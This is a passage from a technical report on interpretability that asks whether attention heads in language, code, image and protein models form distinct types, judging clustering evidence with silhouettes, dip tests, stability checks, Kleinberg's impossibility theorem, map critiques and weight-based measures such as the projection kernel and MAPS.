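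Small samples can also show peaks that don't reflect real groups. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students arranged by height, which appears to show two peaks even though all the students were men. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so a bump in a chart of their scores is weak evidence of a real group by itself.

The **dip test** formally checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. It takes the share of heads that score below each value and compares this curve with the closest one that a single-peaked distribution could produce. The dip is the largest difference between the two curves. In *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) apply the test to the shapes of mouse neurons. They project the members of two neighbouring clusters onto the line through the clusters' centres and measure the dip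 along that line.

A large dip means few points lie between the clusters. A small dip doesn't rule out two types, since they may overlap as men's and women's heights do, or one type may have too few members to produce a visible peak. The dip also depends on the choice of line. If researchers describe each head by more numbers than there are heads, they can find a line that separates two groups even in random data. It would be safer to choose the line using some of the heads and measure the dip on the rest.

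### Groups that return when the clustering is repeated

Another check is to repeat the clustering with a different random start or only part of the data. Researchers often compare two runs with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of points that are together in both runs or separate in both, and corrects for chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

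Weis and colleagues tested agreement between repeated runs on artificial data with 20 known clusters. When the clusters were compact, runs that looked for 20 groups agreed closely, with an agreement index of at least 0.85. When the clusters overlapped heavily, agreement declined as the number of groups rose, and nothing indicated that 20 was the right number. Disagreement between runs may therefore mean that the data form a continuum, or that real groups overlap too much for the algorithm to recover them.

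Agreement between repeated runs is ambiguous evidence too. Guan and colleagues fitted their clusters ten times, each time on a random half of the data, and over 95 percent of heads kept the same group throughout. This shows that the result does not depend on a few unusual data points. But they also call their results with three and five groups stable, so they could not have used stability to determine how many types there are. K-means will split an evenly filled line of points near the middle almost every time. A round cloud has no preferred place to split, so its groups change from run to run. Checking stability is therefore a good way to detect arbitrary splits in round clouds, but it works much less well for long ones.

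### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A better algorithm could not remove all of these decisions. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have three properties that each seem reasonable:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same number does not change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible grouping of the points, some set of distances produces it.
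- Consistency: moving members of the same group closer together, or members of different groups further apart, does not change the groups.

Richness, scale invariance and consistency contradict each other. By richness, some set of distances makes the method put every point in its own group. By scale invariance, it still does so if all the distances shrink almost to nothing. Since any two points are in different groups, consistency allows the distances between them to grow by any amount without changing the result. Shrinking and growing the distances this way can produce any set of distances, so the method must always put every point in its own group, which violates richness. Kleinberg proves more generally that a method with scale invariance and consistency can never return one grouping for some distances and a finer version of it for others.

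A clustering method can satisfy any two of the three properties. Kleinberg's examples all merge the nearest points first and differ only in when they stop. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency.

Most replies reject consistency. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David show how moving six good clusters apart can leave three better ones. Suppose six tight groups lie at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a line, and are then moved to 0, 10, 1000, 1010, 2000 and 2010. No two groups are closer together than before, but three pairs now look more natural than six groups. Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the properties to scores of clustering quality. Changing the distances in this way must not lower the original grouping's score,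 but another grouping may now score higher. Stated this way, the three properties no longer conflict.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues want a stronger guarantee, that the groups stay the same unless the natural number of groups has changed. Merging nearest points provides this guarantee, and so does k-means when the clusters are similar in size and far enough apart. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) shows that a version of k-means satisfies all three of Kleinberg's original properties if the gaps between clusters are wide enough, but the gaps it needs are very large.

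The theorem does not show that types of head are unreal. These replies suggest that the choice of method matters little when groups are far apart. It matters much more for heads like C in the earlier table, which changed groups when the method changed.

### Groups seen on a map

Like Guan and colleagues, many researchers judge clusters by eye from a t-SNE or UMAP map. The sharpest dispute over this practice is in biology, where researchers map thousands of cells by the activity of their genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map. On average, more than 70 percent of the cells in the two lists combined appeared in only one of them.

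They also found that structure can come from the method. When they fitted a UMAP map to real cells and then placed evenly spread random points on it, the points formed a structure like that of the cells. They drew elephant-shaped maps that preserved the distances within and between cell types about as well as UMAP did. They warn that a map often cannot confirm a clustering, because common software computes both from the same graph of nearest neighbours.

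Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that preserving distances is the wrong standard. In their tests, a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map had the same cell type more than 90 percent of the time, compared with less than 62 percent on the elephant-shaped map or a two-dimensional PCA map. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP distort distances and lose many exact neighbours, but recommend the maps for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the full data. Chari and Pachter consider the maps counterproductive even for that.

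The reply is a convincing defence of using maps for exploration, but it does not make them evidence that separate groups exist. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding a constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's maps unchanged. Suppose there are two groups, with points 1 apart within a group and 3 apart between groups, which gives a silhouette of 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10 and about 10.4. The silhouette falls to 0.04, but the map can still show two clearly separate clusters.

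The clusters on a map can also change with the settings or between runs. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* warns that t-SNE can show very different numbers of clusters depending on its neighbourhood setting, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* shows that two UMAP runs with the same settings can differ. The four islands on Guan and colleagues' map were a good reason to investigate four groups, but the groups needed evidence that did not come from the map.

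### Four tests for a type of component

Each statistic above can fail in a known way, so a convincing case for a type needs several kinds of evidence. Four tests cover most of what a label promises:

1. **Separation.** Fewer components lie between the groups than one would expect if a single continuous population had produced the same overall spread. The silhouette, gap statistic and dip test all bear on this.
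2. **Stability.** The same groups return with different texts, random starts and subsets of components, and after reasonable changes to the settings, including the number of groups.
3. **Agreement between independent measurements.** Groups found with one kind of measurement, such as attention patterns, also appear in another that researchers did not compute from the first, such as OV weights.
4. **Prediction of interventions.** Knowing a component's group helps predict what will happen when someone ablates or alters it, beyond what its layer or a simple score already predicts.

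Under the strict view of natural kinds, a real group must pass a test of separation. Boyd's view requires a test of agreement, and Dupré's pluralism requires a test of some kind of prediction. The categories of men and women would fail a separation test based on height alone but easily pass an agreement test.

It is easy to overestimate how independent two methods of grouping are. The templates and clusters in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* used the same attention profiles, so their agreement shows only that two ways of processing one measurement give similar answers. This is closer to evidence of stability than to independent confirmation.

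The fourth test matters because similar attention patterns do not show what the heads contribute. *Attention Head Labels* recommends treating a label as a hypothesis until someone has checked what the head writes and whether changing it changes the behaviour in question.

Guan and colleagues tried a version of this test by removing one group of heads at a time from BERT-large. Accuracy on the question-answering task fell from 82.9 percent to 4.6 percent without the diagonal heads, but only to 79.9 percent without the dense heads. The two groups are almost the same size, so the number of heads removed cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that the grouping captures something that affects the model's performance, but weaker evidence for four distinct types, because the damage might increase gradually with how locally a head attends. Depth could also explain some of the difference,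 since the dense heads are mostly in the early layers while the diagonal heads appear at almost every depth.

### Heads that share only a layer

Depth can make heads look alike even if they have different functions. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream at the same stage of processing, so their measurements may be similar for that reason alone. *Pruning as a Lens* (Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues, 2026) found a strong effect of depth in DINOv2, a family of image models. In the smaller of two versions, clustering largely separated the heads in the last few layers from the rest, although some late heads resembled early ones. Someone who saw only the two clusters could easily have given them functional names.

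A **within-layer control** tests whether a grouping reflects anything besides layer depth. Researchers shuffle the group labels among the heads in each layer, recalculate the score that supported the grouping, and repeat this many times. Suppose a model has four layers of six heads, and one group consists of all 12 heads in the first two layers. Shuffling within layers leaves this group unchanged, so the evidence for it could be due to depth alone. If the group instead has three heads in every layer, shuffling changes which heads belong to it, and a real type should score clearly better than the shuffled versions.

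One can also predict a property from depth alone, then add the label and see how much the prediction improves. Weis and colleagues did something similar for biological neurons, where depth means distance below the surface of the brain. Depth alone explained 21 percent of the variation in one feature of the neurons' shape, while depth and the neurons' responses to images together explained 28 percent. The improvement showed that the link between shape and response was not just a side effect of depth.

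Controlling for layer can also remove real differences. A type's function may confine it to a few layers. An induction head, for example, must come after the head that supplies its information. The name movers in GPT-2 small are in layers 9 and 10, so comparing them with heads from layer 0 would exaggerate how distinctive they are, while subtracting everything typical of their layers might hide part of what they do. Comparing name movers 9.6 and 9.9 with the ten other heads in layer 9 avoids both problems. If the two resemble each other more than they resemble those ten, depth cannot be the reason. But if a type filled an entire layer and appeared nowhere else, comparisons within layers could not detect it, and the evidence would have to come from interventions.

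## What groups appear when heads are clustered by where they attend?

Most researchers who cluster attention heads start from the attention pattern, because it is easy to record and has the same form in different models, even when the models' vectors differ in size. These studies began in 2019 with language models and now cover models of code, images and proteins. They regularly find a few broad groups, such as heads that read nearby tokens, heads that concentrate on a few special tokens, and heads that spread their attention widely. Narrower groups appear much less often. Induction heads formed a clear cluster only in a study that included an induction score among its measurements, and name movers did not form a cluster in any of the studies.

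### Comparing BERT's heads pair by pair

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded where each of the 144 heads in BERT-base attended on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each passage had two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens, with a marker at the start and a separator after each paragraph.

They compared heads directly, without a list of features. At each token, a head's attention weights form a probability distribution over positions, and the **Jensen-Shannon divergence** measures how much two such distributions differ. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

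JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ).

The distance between two heads is the sum of these values over all tokens. The invented weights below show the calculation for one token.

| Position | Head P | Head Q | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two tokens back | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Preceding token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For head P, the first token contributes 0.50 × log₂(0.50 / 0.25) = 0.50. The preceding token contributes 0.50 × log₂(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, so KL(P‖M) is 0.50. The same steps give 0.50 for KL(Q‖M), so the divergence is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

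The measure compares attention weights position by position and ignores how close two positions are. A head that attends only to the previous token and a head that attends only to the token before that have no overlap, so their divergence is 1, the same as between a previous-token head and a head that attends only to the first token. Heads would therefore not form a group merely because they all attend to nearby tokens.

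Clark and colleagues then plotted the heads as points in two dimensions, matching the distances between heads as closely as possible. They report several clear clusters, which often match behaviours they had already described. Four heads, for example, give more than half their attention to the preceding token, and five give more than half to the next one. Some heads in the early layers spread their attention so widely that no word gets more than about a tenth of it.

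They judged these clusters by eye on a map that marked the known behaviours, so the evidence has the same weakness as other visual maps. But the distance measure uses no information about named types, so of the evidence for the broad attention shapes, this small study's is the least influenced by predefined categories.

Heads in the same layer also tended to lie close together. Clark and colleagues found this a bit surprising, because earlier work had improved translation models by encouraging heads to differ. They suggested that the similarity may come from dropout applied to attention weights during training. Because heads in the same layer are similar, a cluster on the map could reflect little more than depth.

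Sink heads in particular vary with depth. In BERT, early heads often attend to the opening marker, middle heads to the separator, and late heads to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, the separator receives over half of all attention. A definition of sink heads that mentions only the first token would miss most of this pattern.

Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to the separator when the head's usual function does not apply. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Someone who averaged this head's attention over all words could easily mistake it for an attention sink.

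### Four groups in BERT-large

Guan and colleagues replaced the pairwise distance with 21 averaged measurements and obtained the dense, diagonal, vertical, and mixed groups described earlier. To see what each group's attention pattern contributes, they made the heads in one group at a time attend evenly to every token. Without this change, the model answered 82.9 percent of questions correctly.

| Group | Share of heads | Where it mostly appears | Accuracy with even attention |
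|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26% | early layers | 74.7% |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | middle layers | 9.1% |
| Vertical | 13% | late layers | 53.2% |
| Diagonal | 26% | almost all layers | 1.3% |

Removing the vertical heads, which attend mostly to markers and punctuation, lowered performance by only 1.4 percentage points, but making them attend evenly lowered it by almost 30. Performance therefore depends little on what these heads normally write, but drops sharply when they write something else. This fits the idea that heads do nothing when they attend to special tokens, and it is stronger evidence that sink heads are a type than the shape of the cluster is.

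Guan and colleagues based their features on patterns that earlier researchers had noticed. They measured attention to the special tokens because vertical stripes fall there, and attention by distance because this separates diagonal patterns from dense ones. These features made k-means likely to produce familiar groups, although it could still have produced groups that nobody recognised.

Heads in the largest group combine the dense and vertical patterns that define two other groups. Dense heads are mostly in early layers, vertical heads mostly in late layers, and the combined heads mostly in between. K-means would produce much the same three groups from a continuum that shifts gradually with depth, so they may not be distinct types. There is stronger evidence that diagonal heads are a separate group, since they appear at almost every depth and removing them does far more damage.

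"Diagonal" is still a coarse category. The features add attention to earlier and later tokens at the same distance, so a previous-token head and a next-token head look alike, although the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them would be the maximum possible. Each distance band also covers a sixteenth of the text, so in a passage of 320 tokens, the nearest band includes about 20 tokens on either side. The cluster therefore supports the label "local head" but not the narrower "previous-token head".

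Induction heads could not have appeared as a type either. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current word, and the distance to that token varies from word to word. Averaging over 1,000 passages would spread its attention across many bands, so the head would probably look dense.

### Describing a head by more than its average

Averages also hide variation between texts. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the preceding token in half of all texts and 0.1 in the other half has the same average as a head that always gives 0.5.

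*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, an undated online project, keeps this variation. Its pipeline has five steps:

1. Run several models on varied prompts and save the attention patterns.
2. Compute a set of hand-made features for each pattern.
3. Put the features on a common scale and apply PCA.
4. Treat each head as a cloud of points, one for each pattern, and measure the distances between clouds.
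5. Use the distances to place each head at a single point.

The result is a **behavioural embedding**, a space in which heads that behave alike lie close together. In the example above, the first head's cloud has two clumps and the second head's has one, so a suitable distance measure would separate the two heads. The project provides interactive tools for finding heads with similar patterns and for locating known classes in the space. A user could check, for example, whether the 16 heads that pass a preset induction test are neighbours. But the pipeline still starts from features that people chose, so it cannot group heads by a property those features don't capture.

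### Attention patterns as pictures

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the hand-made features as well. They treated each attention pattern as a grey-scale picture and trained a neural network to describe it. Their method, AP-MAE, works as follows:

1. Record attention patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, on Java files cut to 256 tokens. Each pattern is a grid of 256 by 256 weights.
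2. Take logarithms of the weights, because a few tokens otherwise dominate the picture.
3. Divide the picture into squares of 32 by 32, hide half of them, and train the network to fill them in. Each network trained on 72 million patterns.
4. Use the trained network to summarise each new pattern as 512 numbers.
5. For each head separately, reduce these to eight numbers with UMAP and cluster them with HDBSCAN.

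In the last two steps, Katzy and colleagues used 11 tasks with 10,000 inputs each, which gave about 110,000 patterns per head. That made 79 million patterns for the smallest model and 211 million for the largest, too many to cluster all at once.

Because the study clusters each head separately, each cluster is a pattern that one head produces, not a group of similar heads. A cluster in one head has no fixed counterpart in another, so the clusters can't be used to identify which heads belong to the same type. The study does show that many heads don't have a single pattern that could define their type. Most heads in the smallest model had only a few clusters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, many heads had a wide variety of clusters, especially in later layers, while the largest model had fewer such heads.

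Some of the pictures showed vertical lines, which earlier studies had linked to rare words or individual letters. Others showed diagonal bands, which Katzy and colleagues compare to induction heads. That comparison is doubtful, because in the example they describe, attention is strongest on the few preceding tokens, as it would be in a local head. When they fed the models random tokens, the most recognisable pattern closely resembled the diagonal-band cluster. Random tokens from a large vocabulary rarely repeat within 256 positions, so matching repeated tokens is unlikely to explain that pattern, and position is a more plausible explanation.

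Other patterns had no established name. Katzy and colleagues found squares containing strong diagonals, which they had not seen in earlier work. The squares recurred at different sizes in different heads but did not appear in the patterns from random tokens. They may therefore depend on the structure of real code, perhaps with tokens attending within a statement or code block, but nobody has tested this.

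Two patterns built from similar squares ended up in different clusters. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which makes the network represent a whole picture rather than its repeated parts. If squares of different sizes reflect the same computation, the clustering has split one type into several. So AP-MAE avoids hand-made features, but its clusters still depend on which pictures count as alike, which the training task determines indirectly.

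Some evidence suggests that the clusters carry information about what the model does. Katzy and colleagues tested whether a classifier could predict if the model's next token was correct, using only the cluster that each head's pattern fell into. The model was correct in half the examples, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The classifier was right 55 to 60 percent of the time for most kinds of identifier and literal, and just over 70 percent for line endings in the largest model. These modest gains support treating the clusters as a useful summary more than as natural kinds.

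### Weak clusters in image models

Książek and colleagues found that clusters of DINOv2's heads largely followed depth, which is the clearest evidence against sharp groups. For each head, they recorded the highest attention weight that a summary token gave to any part of each of 50,000 photographs. They measured how strongly these peaks correlated between heads, then applied spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities where the links are weakest.

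They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 10, in two sizes of model and on two sets of images. All the average silhouettes, which measure how well heads fit their groups, were between about 0.07 and 0.14. The best number of clusters also kept changing:

| Model | Images | Best number of clusters | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | ImageNet | 8 | 0.140 |
| Larger | ImageNet | 2 | 0.082 |
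| Smaller | CIFAR-100 | 7 or 8 | 0.103 |
| Larger | CIFAR-100 | 9 | 0.109 |

Książek and colleagues conclude that the clusters are tendencies rather than sharp groups. This reading is reasonable and more cautious than those of most clustering studies. Even the 12 evenly spaced heads in the earlier example had a silhouette of 0.57. That comparison isn't quite fair, because real groups can have a low silhouette when each point has many noisy measurements, and each head in this study had 50,000.

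The choice of measurement may also have blurred the groups. A peak measures how concentrated a head's attention is, but not where it falls. Two heads that attend to different parts of every image would count as similar if their peaks rose and fell together. The result is therefore evidence against discrete groups of heads based on how concentrated their attention is in these models, but much weaker evidence about groups based on where they attend.

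The same study also names two kinds of head, but it defined these categories by hand rather than finding them by clustering. It treated each attention pattern as a network of image patches and calculated which patches the head links closely. "Convolutional" heads produce horizontal or vertical stripes in the resulting picture. "Router" heads produce a uniform picture with a few isolated spikes, and a head qualifies if its picture passes a numerical threshold on at least 75 percent of images.

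### One pair of profiles in 17 models

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* comes closer to testing whether types recur. Its clustering and its fixed templates picked largely overlapping sets of heads, but where the templates came from matters more than this overlap.

The models had to complete abstract sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. The researchers selected the 20 heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs most resembled recordings of human brain activity on the same task. They measured how each head divided its attention among the seven visible symbols in eight kinds of sequence, then clustered the heads into groups of seven, nine and four. One of the two larger groups attended more to repeated symbols, and the other attended more to the symbol that occurred only once. The remaining four heads resembled both groups. The average attention profiles of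 the two larger groups became the "repetition" and "novelty" templates.

The fixed categories in this study began as data-driven and became imposed when the researchers applied them to other models. To check these categories, the researchers clustered the top 20 heads in each of the 17 models without using the templates. They found between 3 and 13 clusters per model and compared the three largest with the templates, counting a correlation of at least 0.50 as a match. A novelty-like cluster appeared in all 17 models and a repetition-like cluster in 13.

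This is decent evidence that the same kinds of profile recur, but there are two reasons to doubt that they are separate types. The first is that 46.7 percent of all heads match the novelty profile by the same cutoff. With so many matching heads, we would expect a cluster of them in every model, even if no gap separated them from other heads.

Scores for the two templates were also strongly negatively correlated across heads (−0.83), so a head close to one template is usually far from the other. About a third of the selected heads matched neither. "Repetition" and "novelty" may well be two ends of one scale, with many heads in the middle.

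The profiles leave out how much attention the symbols received in total, because the researchers divided each head's seven values by their sum. A head that gives the symbols 2 percent of its attention can therefore have the same profile as one that gives them 90 percent, though the first could be a sink head by the usual definition. This may help explain why removing the heads most similar to the novelty template did less damage, on average, than removing random heads. The researchers say that the names describe attention profiles and not established functions.

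### Three clusters in a protein model

The best match between named types and clusters seems at first to come from biology. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two models trained on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which the models treat as tokens. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy and studied how the models recovered it from the other.

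They first selected the heads that consistently mattered for this task, which were 149 of the 1,152 in ESM-3. By looking at attention patterns, they identified three behaviours:

- Some heads attend at a fixed distance forwards or backwards.
- Some attend from one copy of the segment to the matching position in the other. Pomerants and colleagues call these induction heads, although a model that fills in gaps reads the matching position itself and not the token after it.
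- Some attend to particular amino acids wherever they occur.

They then measured a set of features for each head and ran k-means with three clusters. The clusters had 99, 7 and 43 heads and corresponded to the three behaviours. These are some of their average scores:

| Feature | Fixed distance (99) | Induction (7) | Amino acid (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction score | 0.026 | 0.650 | 0.045 |
| Relative-position score | 0.992 | 0.667 | 0.817 |
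| Amino-acid bias | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.128 |
| Sensitivity to context | 0.080 | 0.761 | 0.283 |
| Sharper attention in repeats | −0.002 | 1.003 | 0.108 |
| Share of the layer's output | 0.288 | 0.462 | 0.193 |

Much of this agreement comes from the choice of features. The researchers designed a feature to measure each behaviour they had seen by eye, shown in the first three rows. They added sensitivity to context, which measures how much a head's attention changes when the input changes, here by replacing the other copy of the segment with similar amino acids. They chose it partly because it helps to separate fixed-distance heads from amino-acid heads. The features also overlap for the induction heads. A head that matches the two copies will almost inevitably score high on sensitivity to context, on the induction score and on sharper attention in repeats. K-means gives each feature the same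 weight, so it counts what is largely one difference three times.

The choice of how many clusters to use also depended partly on the expected result. In ESM-3, the elbow method and the silhouette score both supported three. In ESM-C, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters, but using two tended to merge the fixed-distance and amino-acid heads. Pomerants and colleagues chose three because the elbow method supported it and three clusters were easier to interpret.

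They also report that the clusters differ significantly on every feature, but this test cannot confirm the groups because k-means chooses clusters so that their averages differ on these same features. For example, splitting the 12 evenly spaced heads into 1–6 and 7–12 gives averages of 3.5 and 9.5. An ordinary significance test gives such a difference a probability of less than one in a thousand, even though no gap separates the two groups.

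Some of the result was not guaranteed, however, because designing an induction score does not ensure that any head will get a high one. In ESM-3, the seven induction heads average at least 14 times the score of either other group, and in ESM-C the difference is about twelvefold. Averages can hide heads with intermediate scores, but differences this large make a real gap fairly likely. The last row of the table is useful because it measures how much a head writes, which need not be related to matching repeats. On this measure, the induction heads are clearly highest in ESM-3 but only slightly ahead of the fixed-distance heads in ESM-C (0.322 against 0.297).

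The division between fixed-distance and amino-acid heads is less secure, because in ESM-C the silhouette score was higher with the two groups merged. The amino-acid group is also varied. In ESM-3, 13 of its 43 heads attend unusually sharply within repeated segments, and Pomerants and colleagues found them with a separate rule for outliers. These heads might have formed a separate type if the clustering had used different features or one more cluster.

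A fairer test would be to leave out the induction score and the two features that overlap with it, then check whether the same seven heads still clustered together. If they did, the cluster would be evidence for the type. The study shows only that a few heads score very differently from the rest on measurements designed to find them, which is a weaker but still useful result.

### Which named types return without prompting

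Local heads and heads that attend to special tokens are the best-supported groups. Both appear in language models under quite different measurements, and fixed-distance heads also appear in protein models. But these groups are broader than the names researchers use. The diagonal group in BERT-large combines heads that attend to earlier tokens with heads that attend to later ones, and BERT's attention sinks are often separators or punctuation marks instead of the first token. It is doubtful that either group has a clear boundary, since the silhouette scores in image models and the mixed group in BERT-large both suggest gradual variation.

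Several common patterns don't match any of the four types named at the start of this report. A quarter of the heads in BERT-large spread their attention widely, and nearly half the heads in the 17 language models attend more to the symbol that occurs once. The square patterns in code models and the amino-acid heads in protein models suggest that some types depend on the training data. Someone who knew only the types found in English text would have had no reason to look for them.

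These studies have not found a cluster of induction heads without looking for one, but this is weak evidence against the category, because most of the measurements could not have detected it. The choice of text matters as much as the choice of features. Suppose two induction heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the correct position in a repeated random sequence. Their distributions overlap by at least 0.9, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is at most 0.1, and a pairwise comparison would place them close together without using an induction score. On Wikipedia passages with few exact repetitions, the same two heads might have little in common. Clustering heads on repeated text therefore reintroduces part of the category through the input, even if the measurements do not use it.

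Even with better text, identifying the name movers would require measuring what each head writes. Sentences about Mary and John might group the heads that attend to the right name, but that group could include both the name movers and the heads that counteract them.

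## Do weights and causal effects give the same groups as attention patterns?

Groups based on weights and causal effects only partly match those based on attention patterns. Researchers have compared heads by their weights, the vectors they move, how they develop in training, and what happens when someone alters them. Some of the resulting groups also appear in attention patterns, such as the induction heads of one very small model. But these measurements also divide sink heads into different kinds, and they give the same label to some heads that attend in different ways.

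### The same attention with opposite effects

A head's QK and OV circuits share no weights, so two heads can have similar attention patterns but write opposite outputs. For example, two heads might each put 0.60 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.10 on "John", but for each unit of attention, one adds 5 to the score of the name it attends to and the other subtracts 5.

| Head | Effect on "Mary" | Effect on "John" | Change in the gap |
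|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Subtracts | −3.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

If two heads differ only in the sign of W_O, they have the same attention pattern but write opposite outputs. Any measure that uses only attention would therefore treat them as identical. GPT-2 small has similar pairs, such as name mover 9.9 and negative name mover 10.7.

Heads can also produce the same kind of output while attending to different positions. An induction head and a name mover both copy the token they attend to, so a method that used only outputs might group them together.

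### Comparing the directions that heads use

In GPT-2 small the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each of a head's four weight matrices covers 64 of them. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the **projection kernel** to measure how far two of these subspaces overlap. If the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

PK = ‖UᵀU′‖²,

which is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the matrix UᵀU′. It ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. Two subspaces that share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular score 10. For random subspaces of this size, the formula that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive gives an average of about 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.1.

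Elhage and colleagues had proposed a different measure, the **composition score**, in 2021. It multiplies the two heads' matrices and divides the size of the product by the sizes of both, so directions that a head uses strongly count for more. In an invented example, head A writes along direction 1 with strength 10 and direction 2 with strength 1. Head B reads direction 1 with strength 10 and direction 3 with strength 1, and head C reads direction 1 with strength 1 and direction 2 with strength 10.

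| Pair | Directions in common | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| A and C | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.14 |

Neither answer is wrong. The kernel measures how many directions the heads share, and the composition score measures how much can pass along them.

To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by how well an earlier head's output matches what a later head reads. They checked how often the 36 labelled heads in GPT-2 small appeared near the top. The scores below are average precision, which is roughly the share of correct entries averaged down the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels.

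| What the later head uses the output for | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |

The kernel does better in every row, although it is close to chance for values, where two other standard similarity measures score above 0.40. But this test measures which heads work together, not which are alike. A previous-token head and an induction head should score highly as a pair because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, even though they are different types.

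A second test more directly addresses whether heads group by type. It compares queries with queries, keys with keys and so on, and counts a pair as correct if both heads have the same label. With the projection kernel, a pair from the same class ranked above a pair from different classes 81 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the composition score. Average precision was 0.047 for the projection kernel and 0.013 for the composition score. Both are well above chance, since the six induction heads, for example, make up only 15 of 10,296 pairs, but a score of 0.047 means roughly 20 wrong pairs for every correct one.

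The kernel also had higher average precision than the composition score in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. So it links heads of the same named class better than the composition score does, but the link is weak. Some of this link may come from layer depth, since the name movers are all in layers 9 and 10. The kernel gives the same result for W_O and −W_O, so it cannot distinguish a head from one with the same attention pattern and exactly the opposite output.

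Its most convincing success was with head 4.7, which had no label. The head's weights overlapped with those of an unusually large number of earlier and later heads, which led Yamagiwa and colleagues to suspect that it attends to its own position and passes on the information there. They then measured its attention and confirmed that it attends to its own position.

### Reading a head's output from its weights

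The method in Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, does keep track of sign. Called **MAPS**, it calculates how strongly a head would raise the score of each token in the vocabulary after reading any other token. If E turns tokens into vectors and U turns vectors into scores, the full table is

M = E W_VO U,

where W_VO is the head's OV circuit. The calculation doesn't require running the model on any text.

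MAPS can score heads for operations that researchers define in advance. For "country to capital", Elhelo and Geva list pairs such as France and Paris, and check whether "Paris" has one of the ten highest values in the row for "France". The head's score is the share of pairs that pass. To find heads that suppress capitals, they reverse the signs and repeat the check. They scored heads for 20 operations in six models, with a stricter check for copying and a looser one for models with larger vocabularies.

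A head "implements" an operation if it passes for at least 15 percent of the pairs, so three countries out of 20 would be enough. Elhelo and Geva chose this cutoff partly by comparing real heads with randomly initialised ones. The cutoff helps exclude noise but doesn't mark a gap between types of head. They report that many heads perform the same operation to varying degrees, rather than a few heads scoring far above the rest.

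The scores predict the effect of removing the heads. In Pythia 12B, an open language model, Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 of the heads that scored highest for an operation and compared the damage with that from removing random heads.

| Operation | Accuracy before | Without its heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing its heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
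| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

This is strong evidence for the first two operations, because the model lost one ability and kept the others. The heads that form comparatives are less specialised, since removing them also damaged unrelated tasks.

MAPS gives little support to the idea that each head has one type. In GPT-2 XL, 38 percent of the heads with any label perform operations from more than one of four broad categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms. In Llama-3.1 70B, the share is 11 percent. In GPT-2 small, the method recovered the name movers and their opposites, and it found 25 more heads with similar operations. It also found further functions in all the heads that earlier studies had named. Some resemblances between heads come from the architecture. In Llama-3.1, groups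 of heads share some of their weights, and heads in the same group often perform the same operations.

Elhelo and Geva also use MAPS without a list of operations. They take the 30 tokens that a head's OV circuit amplifies most, find the five tokens that each one promotes, and ask GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 percent of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head turned "day" into "month" and "month" into "year", an operation that wasn't on the list. In 80 percent of the cases checked, GPT-4o agreed with human judgments about whether a pattern existed. This method describes each head separately, so someone would still have to group the descriptions.

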